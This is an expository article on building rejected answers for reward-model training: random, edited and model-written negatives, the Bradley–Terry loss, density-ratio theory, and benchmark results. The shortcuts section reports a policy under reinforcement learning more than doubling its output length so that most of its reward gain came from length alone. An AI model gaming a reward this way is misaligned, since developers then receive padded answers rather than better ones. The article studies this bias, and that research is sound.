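# Synthetic Rejected Answers for Training Reward Models: Random, Edited and Model-Written Negatives Compared

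## Reward models, preference pairs and three ways to make the rejected answer

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score that should rise with the quality of the response. Developers of language models need such a score because no formula exists for most of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and fit with the request. People can compare two answers and say which is better, and a reward model generalises from many such comparisons to answers that nobody has compared. Its training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, with the better response marked chosen and the worse marked rejected. Developers can manufacture the rejected response, or negative, more easily than the chosen one, since there are many easy ways to get a bad answer.

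A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. In the standard design, described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token of the response.

The score has two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a policy (the language model whose outputs the reward model scores) writes N responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the policy to produce responses that score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of this at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked people to pick the best of four texts by a language model, fitted a reward model to the choices, and then trained the language model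 against it. They subtracted from each reward a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from the original model, partly to keep its outputs within the range where the reward model's scores were still meaningful. Developers train a reward model on one set of answers and then use it to score another, and the choice of negatives determines much of the training set.

### The training loss

The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Write s for the score. The model sets the probability that the chosen response wins the comparison at

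P = exp(s(chosen)) / [exp(s(chosen)) + exp(s(rejected))] = σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The second form follows from dividing top and bottom by exp(s(chosen)). Training then minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected response scores 1, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13. If they are equal, the loss is 0.69.

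The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so scores of 103 and 101 give the same loss as 3 and 1. More generally, a developer could add a constant c(prompt) to every score for a given prompt without changing the loss, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Training therefore fixes the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. This does no harm in best-of-N, where all N candidates answer the same prompt, but it means that a score of 3 on one question and 2 on another can't be used to judge which answer is better. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, worried that the scores could drift or grow too large under noisy labels, so they added a penalty on the squared scores that pulls them towards zero.

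The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 1 − P, the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. A pair's weight in the parameter update is therefore 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 at a difference of 2, and about 0.002 at 6. This matters for the choice of negatives because a pair that the reward model already separates by a wide margin adds almost nothing to training.

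### One question, three rejected answers

For the question "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?", the chosen answer might be "Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air above it. Air pressure is lower on a mountain, so water reaches that point at a lower temperature." A developer can get a rejected answer in three ways without an annotator.

| Construction | Rejected answer |
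|---|---|
| Random negative | "Knead the dough for ten minutes, then leave it under a damp cloth until it has doubled in size. A cold kitchen will slow the rise." |
| Edited negative | "Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air above it. Air pressure is **higher** on a mountain, so water reaches that point at a lower temperature." |
| Model-written negative | "Mountain air holds less oxygen, and water has to take up oxygen before it can form bubbles. With less of it to take up, the bubbles form sooner and the water boils at a lower temperature." |

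A random negative is text that belongs to another prompt or document, such as a paragraph about bread paired with an unrelated question. The text itself may be good, and it is wrong only as an answer to that question. Fan and colleagues get their random negatives from web pages. They cut each text into a beginning and a continuation, treat the true continuation as chosen, and use the continuations of the other texts in the same training batch as rejected. With these in-batch negatives, a batch of 32 texts yields 32 × 31 = 992 pairs.

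The edited negative is a copy of the chosen answer with one damaging change. Here only one word changes, and everything else stays the same, including the length, tone, vocabulary and even the correct conclusion. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the same kind of edit to image captions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, where two brown horses beside a red fence become two brown horses beside a blue fence. They edit the captions with simple string operations and no language model.

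A model-written negative is a new answer that a language model writes under an instruction or condition that makes it worse. The oxygen story is fluent, on topic and about the right length, but it is false from the first sentence.

A rejected answer is an edited negative if it keeps nearly all the text of the chosen answer, whoever or whatever made the change. For example, a language model that swaps "lower" for "higher" in the good answer produces an edited negative. If the model instead reads the good answer and writes a new, worse one, the result is model-written. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a borderline case. Its method shows a language model a first response and instructs it to write a second that is better or worse in several named respects, such as coverage and accuracy. The second response is based on the first, but Shen and colleagues want it to be clearly distinct,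 so it counts as model-written.

None of these methods guarantees that the rejected answer is worse than the chosen one. An edit may replace a word with a harmless synonym, and a language model told to write a bad answer may write a good one. A response labeled as rejected that is as good as the chosen one is a false negative, and each method produces them in a different way.

### Judged pairs, the usual alternative

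Most work on reward models instead uses judged pairs. A developer samples two responses without trying to make either one bad, and a person, a language model or an automatic checker then ranks them. For the boiling-water question, a policy might give one answer that explains vapour pressure and another that refers vaguely to "thin air", and an annotator would prefer the first.

Human judgment costs money and, perhaps a bigger problem, takes time. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-judged pair costs about $1.30. This is the low end of a $1.30 to $1.55 range, which they calculated by dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples. Their own pairs, which one language model generated and another judged, cost about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. *Skywork-Reward-V2*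 (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, reports a lower human cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but its team of fewer than 20 annotators completed only 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, and the work took about nine months.

The labels are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of one set of summaries. Banerjee and colleagues compared two options at a time. Two of them labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. A language-model judge matched each of them between 66% and 78% of the time, roughly as often as they matched each other. These figures are rough because 50 comparisons is a small sample. The model that labelled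 their training pairs voted 32 times on each pair, and on average about nine in ten votes favoured the same answer. That consistency is weak reassurance, because a biased model can repeat the same error in every vote.

Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off between judged and manufactured pairs. In a judged pair, both responses are typical of what the language model produces, but the label may be wrong. If the developer decides in advance which response will be worse, the label is more reliable, but the worse response no longer resembles what the model would have written unprompted. Manufactured negatives help when this mismatch does less harm than the labeling errors they avoid. Shen and colleagues argue that their own method meets this condition. The condition matters even more when the rejected answer is off-topic, such as a paragraph about bread.

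### What RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure

Disagreement among annotators also makes test sets less reliable. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that it caps accuracy on older human preference sets at 60% to 70%. Their benchmark instead uses pairs with a checkable reason why one response is better. It has 2,985 prompts in four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), plus a few of the older sets at half weight. The reward model scores both responses to each prompt, and accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the chosen response scores higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

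*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, on which reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In most domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and its score also depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

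Accuracy on both benchmarks therefore measures how well a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, using responses that the benchmark makers selected. Benchmark makers face the same problem as people who build training data, because they also need rejected answers. RewardBench pairs correct code with buggy code, and also uses answers to a slightly different prompt. For factuality, RewardBench 2 takes some of its rejected answers from a model instructed to make subtle factual errors, so these are model-written negatives. For mathematics, it uses wrong answers that models produced naturally. A reward model trained on one kind of rejected answer may well have an advantage on the parts of a benchmark that use a similar kind, and an overall average would hide this.

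Benchmark accuracy predicts some uses of a reward model better than others. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, but a much weaker link with reinforcement learning results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, found that the original RewardBench score correlated negatively with reinforcement learning results among the top models.

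### Shortcuts, with length as the example

A reward model can lower its training loss using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. Any such feature other than quality is a shortcut. The best-studied shortcut is length. When chosen responses tend to be longer, the model can rank many pairs correctly by preferring the longer response, regardless of content.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets in which longer responses were only slightly more likely to be preferred. The scores of the resulting reward models nevertheless had correlations with length of 0.55 to 0.72. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning raised the average output from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared outputs of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for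 length alone, up to a target. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward. Simulated annotators made those comparisons and may have favored longer answers themselves, but the result still suggests that the learned reward added little beyond length.

Balancing answer lengths in the data is a poor remedy for length bias. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length but reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On a synthetic dataset, where a language model had written the better and worse answers under contrasting prompts, balancing lowered accuracy by seven points and reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later work in which length balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people do want the longer answer. Developers cannot simply remove the effect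 of length, because length is partly a sign of quality.

Newer reward models can still be biased by length, though some favour short answers rather than long ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using a short and a padded version of the correct answers. An older model performed at chance when correct and incorrect answers had ordinary lengths, but readily picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the data against wordiness, showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Other features may also bias reward models. Besides length, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words that the response has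 in common with the prompt.

Word overlap with the question would be enough to reject the paragraph on bread, which never mentions water or mountains. It helps little with the edited answer, which differs from the good one by a single word and so overlaps with the question almost as much. The oxygen story also overlaps enough to pass, but it has a different author from the chosen answer, and a reward model may learn to recognise the author.

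### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about which of these negatives to train on. Fan and colleagues value random continuations for their scale, since web text is plentiful and the pairs need no annotator, and their reward models improved on both versions of RewardBench. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that obviously bad rejected answers may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle truthfulness. Li and colleagues prefer small edits, because an edit changes a fact while keeping author, length and style nearly fixed. Shen and colleagues argue for model-written negatives because a language model with clear instructions can damage an answer in many respects at once, and so produce a wider range of faults than a word swap. A fourth view is that the negatives should be the policy's own mistakes. Li and colleagues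 reach this view from the mathematics of the loss. The ideal score under that loss is a density ratio (how much more likely a response is among the chosen than among the rejected), so it ranks a policy's answers by how little they resemble the manufactured negatives and does not measure how wrong they are. Ziegler and colleagues found practical evidence for something close to this view in 2019. On one summarisation task, people compared a policy whose reward model was repeatedly retrained on its latest outputs with one whose reward model had seen only the original model's text, and they preferred the first 71% of the time. Retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

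## What the choice of rejected answer teaches in theory

Li and colleagues describe the ideal score as a density ratio. A few lines of algebra show why, and the same method works for every kind of negative. It assumes that the reward model has unlimited training data and can give any score to any response. No real reward model meets either condition, so the results describe the scores that the training data favor, which a trained model will at best approximate.

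### From win rates to scores

Take one prompt and two possible responses, a and b. Suppose a share A of the training pairs have a as the chosen response and b as the rejected one, and a share B have them the other way round. Write Δ for the score gap s(a) − s(b). Under the Bradley–Terry loss, these pairs together contribute

−A log σ(Δ) − B log σ(−Δ).

The slope of this expression with respect to Δ is B σ(Δ) − A σ(−Δ), which is zero when σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = A/B. The left side equals e^Δ, so the best gap is

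Δ = log(A/B).

The best reward gap between responses a and b depends only on how often a beats b. If a wins nine of every ten comparisons, the best gap is the natural log of 9, or about 2.2.

In judged pairs, a judge determines the win rate. If the judge prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the judge's rating, the best score gap is r(a) − r(b), regardless of how often the policy writes a or b. The score therefore reproduces the judge's ratings, including any bias in them.

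With manufactured negatives, nobody compares a with b, and the win rate depends only on how often each response turns up on each side. Suppose the developer draws the chosen response from a distribution p and, independently, the rejected response from a distribution q. Then A is p(a)q(b) and B is p(b)q(a), so

Δ = log [p(a)q(b) / (p(b)q(a))] = log [p(a)/q(a)] − log [p(b)/q(b)].

One score produces the right gap for every pair of responses at once:

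s(y) = log [p(y)/q(y)] + constant.

The score is the log ratio of a response's density among chosen answers to its density among rejected ones. Quality, like any other property of a response, affects the score only through how often the response appears in each group.

Li and colleagues also compare each chosen response with rejected responses to other prompts. This replaces the usual separate constant for each prompt with a single constant for the whole dataset, which in theory would make scores comparable across prompts.

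The formula also holds only if every response could appear among both the chosen and the rejected answers. If a response can be chosen but never rejected, its ratio is infinite and training keeps pushing its score up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data violate this condition, because a caption of one photograph cannot be the true caption of another. In practice, a penalty on large weights keeps the scores finite.

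### The origin in noise-contrastive estimation

Statisticians used this result before anyone applied it to reward models. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) fits models that give relative probabilities but lack the constant that makes them sum to one. The method trains a logistic-regression classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. Such a classifier learns the ratio between the two densities, as Gutmann explains in *NCE and its Generalizations*. Since the statistician chose the noise and knows its density, the ratio also gives the density of the data.

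*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) extends the analysis to models that predict a label from an input, such as the next word from the words before it. It compares two versions of the method. The first classifies each label as real or noise, and it can fail to recover the right probabilities if the missing constant varies from input to input and the model is not flexible enough to absorb it. The second ranks the real label above K noise labels for the same input. The constant then cancels, so this version recovers the right probabilities even when the constant varies. With K = 1, the ranking loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss.

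Ma and Collins proved their result for any number of negatives K ≥ 1. In theory, then, using more random negatives per prompt makes the estimate more precise but does not change the quantity being estimated.

In this earlier work, Ma and Collins know the noise distribution and subtract its logarithm from the score inside the loss, so the remaining score describes only the data. Developers of reward models make no such correction, so changing the distribution of the negatives changes the score even if the chosen responses stay the same.

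### Random negatives and association

When a developer takes rejected responses from other prompts at random, q(y) is the overall frequency of response y in the corpus. The best score for a prompt x becomes

s(x, y) = log [p(y given x) / p(y)] + constant.

The logarithm here is the pointwise mutual information of prompt and response, which measures how much more often the response follows this prompt than it appears in general. The same measure is familiar from word2vec, a 2013 method that trains word vectors to separate a word's real neighbours from random words. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that if the random words are drawn at their ordinary frequencies, the product of two word vectors estimates the pointwise mutual information of the two words, up to a constant. Ma and Collins derive a similar result.

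A response can be associated with a prompt without being a good answer to it. Li and colleagues show this with a simple model in which each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. The mix of topics depends on the prompt, but the share of correct responses is the same everywhere. Suppose that 90% of responses to the boiling-water question are about air pressure, compared with 10% of the whole corpus, and that 80% of all responses are correct.

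| Response | Share among chosen | Share among rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure, correct | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | log 9 = 2.2 |
| Air pressure, incorrect | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | log 9 = 2.2 |
| Other topic, correct | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | −log 9 = −2.2 |
| Other topic, incorrect | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | −log 9 = −2.2 |

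The share of correct responses appears in both columns, so it cancels. An answer in which air pressure is "lower" on the mountain gets the same score as one in which it is "higher", and both score 4.4 higher than the paragraph on bread.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that correctness has nothing to do with the prompt. The assumption is reasonable if "correct" means something like carefully written, since careful writers may be equally common on every topic. It is much less reasonable in mathematics, where the same number can be right for one question and wrong for another. In an invented example, not from Li and colleagues, 60% of the texts that follow the question "What is 17 × 24?" give the right answer, 408, and 5% give 398. Each number makes up 1% of answers in the whole corpus. The right answer scores log(0.6/0.01) = log 60, or 4.1, and the wrong one scores log(0.05/0.01)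 = log 5, or 1.6. The correct answer has the stronger association with the question because people who write about 17 × 24 mostly get it right.

It would not always do so. Suppose another 5% of the texts give 4,008, a slip that makes up only 0.05% of answers elsewhere. Its score is log(0.05/0.0005) = log 100, or 4.6, which is higher than the right answer's. Dividing by the overall frequency favours answers that are peculiar to the question, and some mistakes are very peculiar. Random negatives also can't correct a popular misconception. If most pages about mountains gave the oxygen explanation, and it were no more common elsewhere than the true one, it would score higher.

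How much a reward model can learn about correctness from random negatives therefore depends on the text. Fan and colleagues use mathematical web pages, which are a favourable case. They also join documents into one long stream and cut it into consecutive pieces, so continuations in the same batch often share topic, vocabulary and formatting, which makes the negatives less random than their name suggests. If 90% of the rejected continuations were about air pressure too, the topic ratio would be 0.9/0.9 = 1 and topic would add log 1 = 0 to the score. The score would then depend on whether the continuation follows from the beginning, which in mathematics includes whether the next step fits the last one. With such negatives, the independence assumption holds only roughly, because both continuations may come from the same document, which the beginning only partly reveals.

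### Edited negatives and the share of correct originals

Li and colleagues use the same simple model to show what an edit adds. The edit now switches a response from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, and leaves the topic alone. The developer always marks the original as chosen. Let η be the share of originals that are correct. A correct response then beats its incorrect version in a share η of the pairs, and loses to it in a share 1 − η, because some originals were wrong and the edit happened to repair them. The best gap between the correct and the incorrect version is

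Δ = log [η / (1 − η)].

For η = 0.8, the gap is log 4, or about 1.4. Random negatives gave a gap of zero in the same model. Some of the originals can be wrong, since the reward model scores the correct version higher as long as more than half of them are right. If half are right, the gap is zero, and if fewer are, the reward model scores the incorrect version higher.

The gap depends on how reliable the originals are, not on how serious the mistake is. If the originals are equally reliable about the colour of a fence and the dose of a medicine, an edit to either produces the same gap. The edited pairs also contain no information about topic, since both responses in a pair share one. A reward model trained only on edits could therefore score the bread paragraph above a good answer about air pressure. Li and colleagues partly address this problem by including some captions of other images among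 their negatives.

The model leaves out two features of real edits. First, an edit seldom corrects a wrong original. Changing one word of a false caption, for example, usually gives another false caption. Suppose that only one in ten edits to a wrong original makes it correct, and that all wrong versions get the same score. The pairs in which a wrong response is preferred to a correct one then fall from 20% to 2% of the total, and the best gap rises from log 4 to log(0.8/0.02) = log 40, or 3.7, so on this point the model understates the best gap.

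The assumption that an edited response looks exactly like an original one is too optimistic. A word swap can leave a clumsy phrase or contradict a later sentence. If such traces never occurred in originals, a response with a trace would lose every comparison, B would be zero and the best gap would have no upper limit. A reward model could then lower its loss by detecting traces, and harmless edits would strengthen this tendency because the trace is the only difference in those pairs.

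### Why an edit and its original fall outside the density ratio

The formula for edits differs from the density ratio because an edited response is not drawn independently of the original, which largely determines it. Li and colleagues show the effect with two responses, where the first makes up 80% of the originals and the second 20%. The edit always turns each into the other, so the first makes up 20% of the rejected responses and the second 80%.

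The best reward gap between the common response and the rare one is log 4, or about 1.4, because the common response wins 80% of the real pairs and loses 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. The density ratio would set the gap at log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16, or about 2.8, which would be correct if the chosen and rejected answers were drawn independently. The common response would then win in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and lose in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, a ratio of 16 to 1, and the other 32% of pairs would contain the same response twice. Editing never produces such pairs, because an edit always differs from the original answer.

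Li and colleagues' own training falls between the two. In each batch of eight captions, they compare every original with its own edit and with the edits of the other seven captions. Their example then gives 66% wins against 6% losses and a best gap of log 11, or 2.4. Seven-eighths of the comparisons follow the density ratio and one-eighth do not, so the formula only approximates what their loss rewards.

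Training on edits is said to make a reward model rank answers by how little they resemble edited text. That claim follows from the seven-eighths of comparisons that do not pair an original with its own edit. A developer who compared each original only with its own edit would instead get the log [η / (1 − η)] result, plus any traces the edits left.

### Model-written negatives and the author's style

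A bad answer that a language model writes without seeing the good one is closer to an independent draw, so the density ratio applies again. But the chosen and rejected answers may come from different sources, which differ in many ways besides correctness.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones are correct. A correct answer then has a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and an incorrect one has a ratio of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Suppose also that 90% of the chosen answers are in a plain style and 90% of the rejected ones are in a chatty style. Plain style then has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and chatty style has a ratio of 1/9. If style and correctness are independent within each group, an answer's combined ratio is the product of the two.

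| | Plain style | Chatty style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 × 9 = 18 | 2 × 1/9 = 0.22 |
| Incorrect | 1/3 × 9 = 3 | 1/3 × 1/9 = 0.04 |

The score is the logarithm of these figures. Within either style, the correct answer scores higher by log 6, or 1.8. Between styles, a plain incorrect answer scores higher than a chatty correct one by log 13.5, or 2.6, so the reward model assigns a 93% probability to the wrong order. This is the best possible fit to its data, in which style predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did.

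Li and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding model-written negatives. When they did train a reward model to prefer human captions to model-written ones, it scored below chance on a benchmark whose answers all came from models. This is an extreme case of the problem, because the rejected captions had no deliberate faults.

A developer can weaken the effect by having one model write both answers. If the plain style then appeared in 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones, the gap due to style would drop from log 81, or 4.4, to log 2.25, or 0.8, and correctness would outweigh style. But three independent style features with the same 60–40 split would produce a total gap of 2.4, which would outweigh correctness. An instruction to write badly could easily affect three features, for example by making answers vaguer, shorter and less neatly laid out. If the model reads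 the good answer before writing the rejected one, the two answers are no longer independent, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

A reward model can also be trained deliberately to recognise which model wrote an answer. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train a reward model to measure the difference between two policies, then use it to move one policy towards another that has the desired behaviour. This makes sense if resemblance to the target policy is a good measure of quality. It helps less in choosing among 16 answers from one policy, because the same policy wrote them all.

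### What a linear head learns

A reward model that could give any score to any response would reach these ideal values. Li and colleagues train a far more limited model. They freeze the language model and use it to turn each response into a vector of features h, which has 2,048 entries in their smallest model. The score is w · h, a weighted sum of those features, and training adjusts only the weights w.

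Write d for the difference h(chosen) − h(rejected), so that the score gap for a pair is w · d. To keep the weights from growing without limit, add a penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the loss. Setting the slope to zero gives

w = (1/λ) × average of [σ(−w · d) d]

over all the training pairs. (Li and colleagues also include a scaling constant and allow more general penalties.) The factor σ(−w · d) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. The weights therefore point along the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, with the most weight on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

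In an invented example, one feature records whether the colours in a caption are right and another whether the numbers are right. Each edit lowers one feature by 1. If every edit changes a colour, the chosen and rejected captions differ only in the colour feature, and the weight on numbers stays at zero. If three-quarters of the edits change a colour and one-quarter change a number, with λ = 0.1, the weights are 1.44 on colours and 0.78 on numbers. The ratio between the weights is smaller than the 3-to-1 ratio between the edits because each colour pair affects the weights less once the model orders it well.

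The penalised loss has exactly one minimum, which ordinary gradient descent with a small enough step reaches from any starting point. Once the features, loss and penalty are fixed, only the training pairs can change the learned weights. Li and colleagues point out that this does not strictly hold for AdamW, the optimiser they used, whose end point depends on how it rescales each weight. It also does not hold for a reward model whose whole network is trained, since the features then change during training.

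Different negatives can produce different weights without changing benchmark accuracy, because accuracy depends only on whether the preferred answer in each pair scores higher than the rejected one. Two sets of weights that rank every benchmark pair the same way may still rank many other responses differently. Li and colleagues found something close to this: two heads trained on different edits had almost equal accuracy on one benchmark but differed when judging hallucinations.

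### Length and other nuisance features

Statisticians would call length a nuisance feature because it affects the score but isn't what they want to measure. Li and colleagues credit Fan and colleagues with an invariance theorem that gives the coefficient of a nuisance feature in the ideal score, and describe their own density-ratio result as a restatement of that theorem for their loss. In the simplest case, the feature is independent of everything else among both the chosen and the rejected responses. The density ratio then implies that the feature contributes the logarithm of its share among the chosen responses divided by its share among the rejected ones, which is zero only when the two shares are equal.

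Equal shares are not enough when length is tied to content, as Li and colleagues show with a numerical counterexample. To make it concrete, suppose each response is either a fact or an explanation, and either short or long.

| | Share among chosen | Share among rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fact | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Long fact | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| Short explanation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
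| Long explanation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Half the responses in each group are short and half are long, but length still affects every score, raising it for longer explanations and lowering it for longer facts. To remove this effect, the developer would have to match lengths separately within each kind of content. That may not be desirable here, since people may well want short facts and long explanations.

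Edits that swap one word for another don't teach a reward model how much length should count, because both responses in a pair have the same length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score for every word. A 50-word original and its 50-word edit both gain 5 points, so the difference between their scores stays the same, and so does the loss. When the same model later compares a 50-word answer with an 80-word one, the longer answer gets 3 extra points. Keeping length fixed within each pair stops the model from using length as a clue during training, but does not train it to ignore length afterwards. The size of the per-word bonus depends on other things, such as the starting network.

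If each original were compared only with its own edit, a simple penalty on a linear head would pull an unused length coefficient to zero. Li and colleagues' loss also compares each original with the edited captions of seven other images, which differ in length. The coefficient then depends on the average length gap between unrelated captions, weighted towards the pairs that the head gets wrong, and that average need not be zero. About a third of their edits also change the length, mostly by dropping sentences or replacing the end of a caption, so the rejected captions are about 5% shorter overall. With the same method of making negatives, the head's scores fell with length on their 2-billion-parameter model and rose with length on their 8-billion-parameter model.

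## The case for random continuations

Building preference pairs from web text doesn't require annotators to compare answers or a language model to write them, and using more pages produces more pairs.

The saving depends on what the random pairs replace. Fan and colleagues estimated the cost of using GPT-4o to write both answers and judge every pair in ten public preference datasets, about 849,000 pairs in all. Writing the answers would cost $3,700 and judging them $1,979, for a total of about two-thirds of a cent per pair. Random pairs therefore save very little for a developer who already uses a model as the judge, but a great deal for one who would otherwise pay people more than a dollar per pair.

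A better argument for random negatives is that they train a reward model to use the prompt. In most judged pairs, both responses address the prompt, so the model can often predict the preferred one from length or style alone. A good paragraph from another page is wrong only because it doesn't fit the prompt, so the model has to compare the two to reject it.

### From web pages to training pairs

Fan and colleagues cut their stream of mathematical web pages every 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each piece are the prompt, and the other 1,024 are the chosen response. Each training batch contains B pieces. The reward model scores every prompt with every response, which gives a B × B table with one row per prompt. The diagonal holds the scores of the true continuations, and the other responses in each row are negatives for that row's prompt. The loss compares each diagonal score with the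 other B − 1 scores in its row and averages the results.

Suppose a batch contains four pieces of text. Two come from the same page of geometry problems, one from a discussion of optics and one from a page on compound interest. The scores in this example are invented.

| Beginning | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 | Continuation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Height of a room | **2.0** | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
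| 2. Diagonal of a box | 1.5 | **2.0** | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3. Path of a light ray | −1.0 | −1.0 | **2.0** | −1.0 |
| 4. Compound interest | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | **2.0** |

In ten of the batch's twelve pairs, the true continuation scores 3 points higher, and the loss is 0.05. In the two pairs that set one geometry passage against the other, it scores only 0.5 points higher, and the loss is 0.47. The average loss is 0.12. Each geometry pair has a weight of 0.38 in the update and each of the others 0.05, so the two geometry pairs account for about 60% of the total weight.

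The score-centring penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the mean squared score of the true continuations and that of the negatives. In this batch that is 0.01 × (4 + 1.21), or 0.05. Adding 10 to every score would raise the penalty to 2.3.

Random continuations require no newly written text, but the reward model still has to score them. All the main experiments use 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 pieces. With 32 pieces per batch, that gives some 220 updates and 220,000 pairs, and the reward model has to process each piece's prompt 32 times, once with each response. This is still efficient, since a batch yields 992 pairs from 1,024 readings, whereas an ordinary preference pair needs two readings of its own. However, the 220,000 pairs are far from independent because they reuse the same 7,200 pieces.

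### Gains on RewardBench 2

Most of the experiments start from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that has not been trained to follow instructions. Fan and colleagues add a scoring layer with random weights and measure how much training raises accuracy. By default, they train on FineMath, a collection of web pages, in batches of 32.

| Training run | Mathematics | Safety | Other parts | Overall |
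|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| A different set of mathematical pages | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |

Larger batches help most in mathematics, while the other parts gain little beyond a batch size of 16. Training on the better-written FineMath pages also gives better results than training on InfiMM-WebMath. Other researchers had already found that FineMath was better for ordinary language-model training, so higher-quality text seems to improve reward models too.

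These are peak gains, meaning each curve's highest score during training minus its starting score. Different parts of the benchmark can peak at different times. With batches of 8, for example, the peak gains in the six domains average about 2.6 points, but the overall score never rose by more than 1.0. Taking the peak also counts some random fluctuation as progress. Fan and colleagues tried five random scoring layers on the Llama 3B model before any training and got an average accuracy of about 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. Given that much variation, a peak gain of one point means little, though 7.7 points is harder to dismiss.

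The final scores are low. The Llama 3B reward model reached 36.2%, while random guessing would score about 25%. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size, trained on curated preference pairs, scores 74.7%, and a version with 0.6 billion parameters scores 61.3%. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model already trained to follow instructions, the method reached 57.0%, fifth among eleven reward models of that size. Much of that score may come from the starting model. Fan and colleagues note that their instruction-tuned models started with higher scores and gained very little from larger batches.

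The supply of web text is practically unlimited, but these experiments use a tiny amount of it. Accuracy on both versions of RewardBench was still rising at 11 million tokens. On held-out web text, though, the average gap between true and mismatched continuations levelled off after about 2 million. It is an open question whether a thousand times more text would bring the method close to curated data.

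### Neighbouring passages as negatives

The difference between +7.7 and +0.8 in the table comes from where the cuts fall. In the standard recipe, a cut can fall anywhere, usually mid-sentence. In the alternative, Fan and colleagues split each document into sentences, packed whole sentences into blocks, discarded blocks that were too short, and cut each remaining block at the sentence boundary nearest the desired length.

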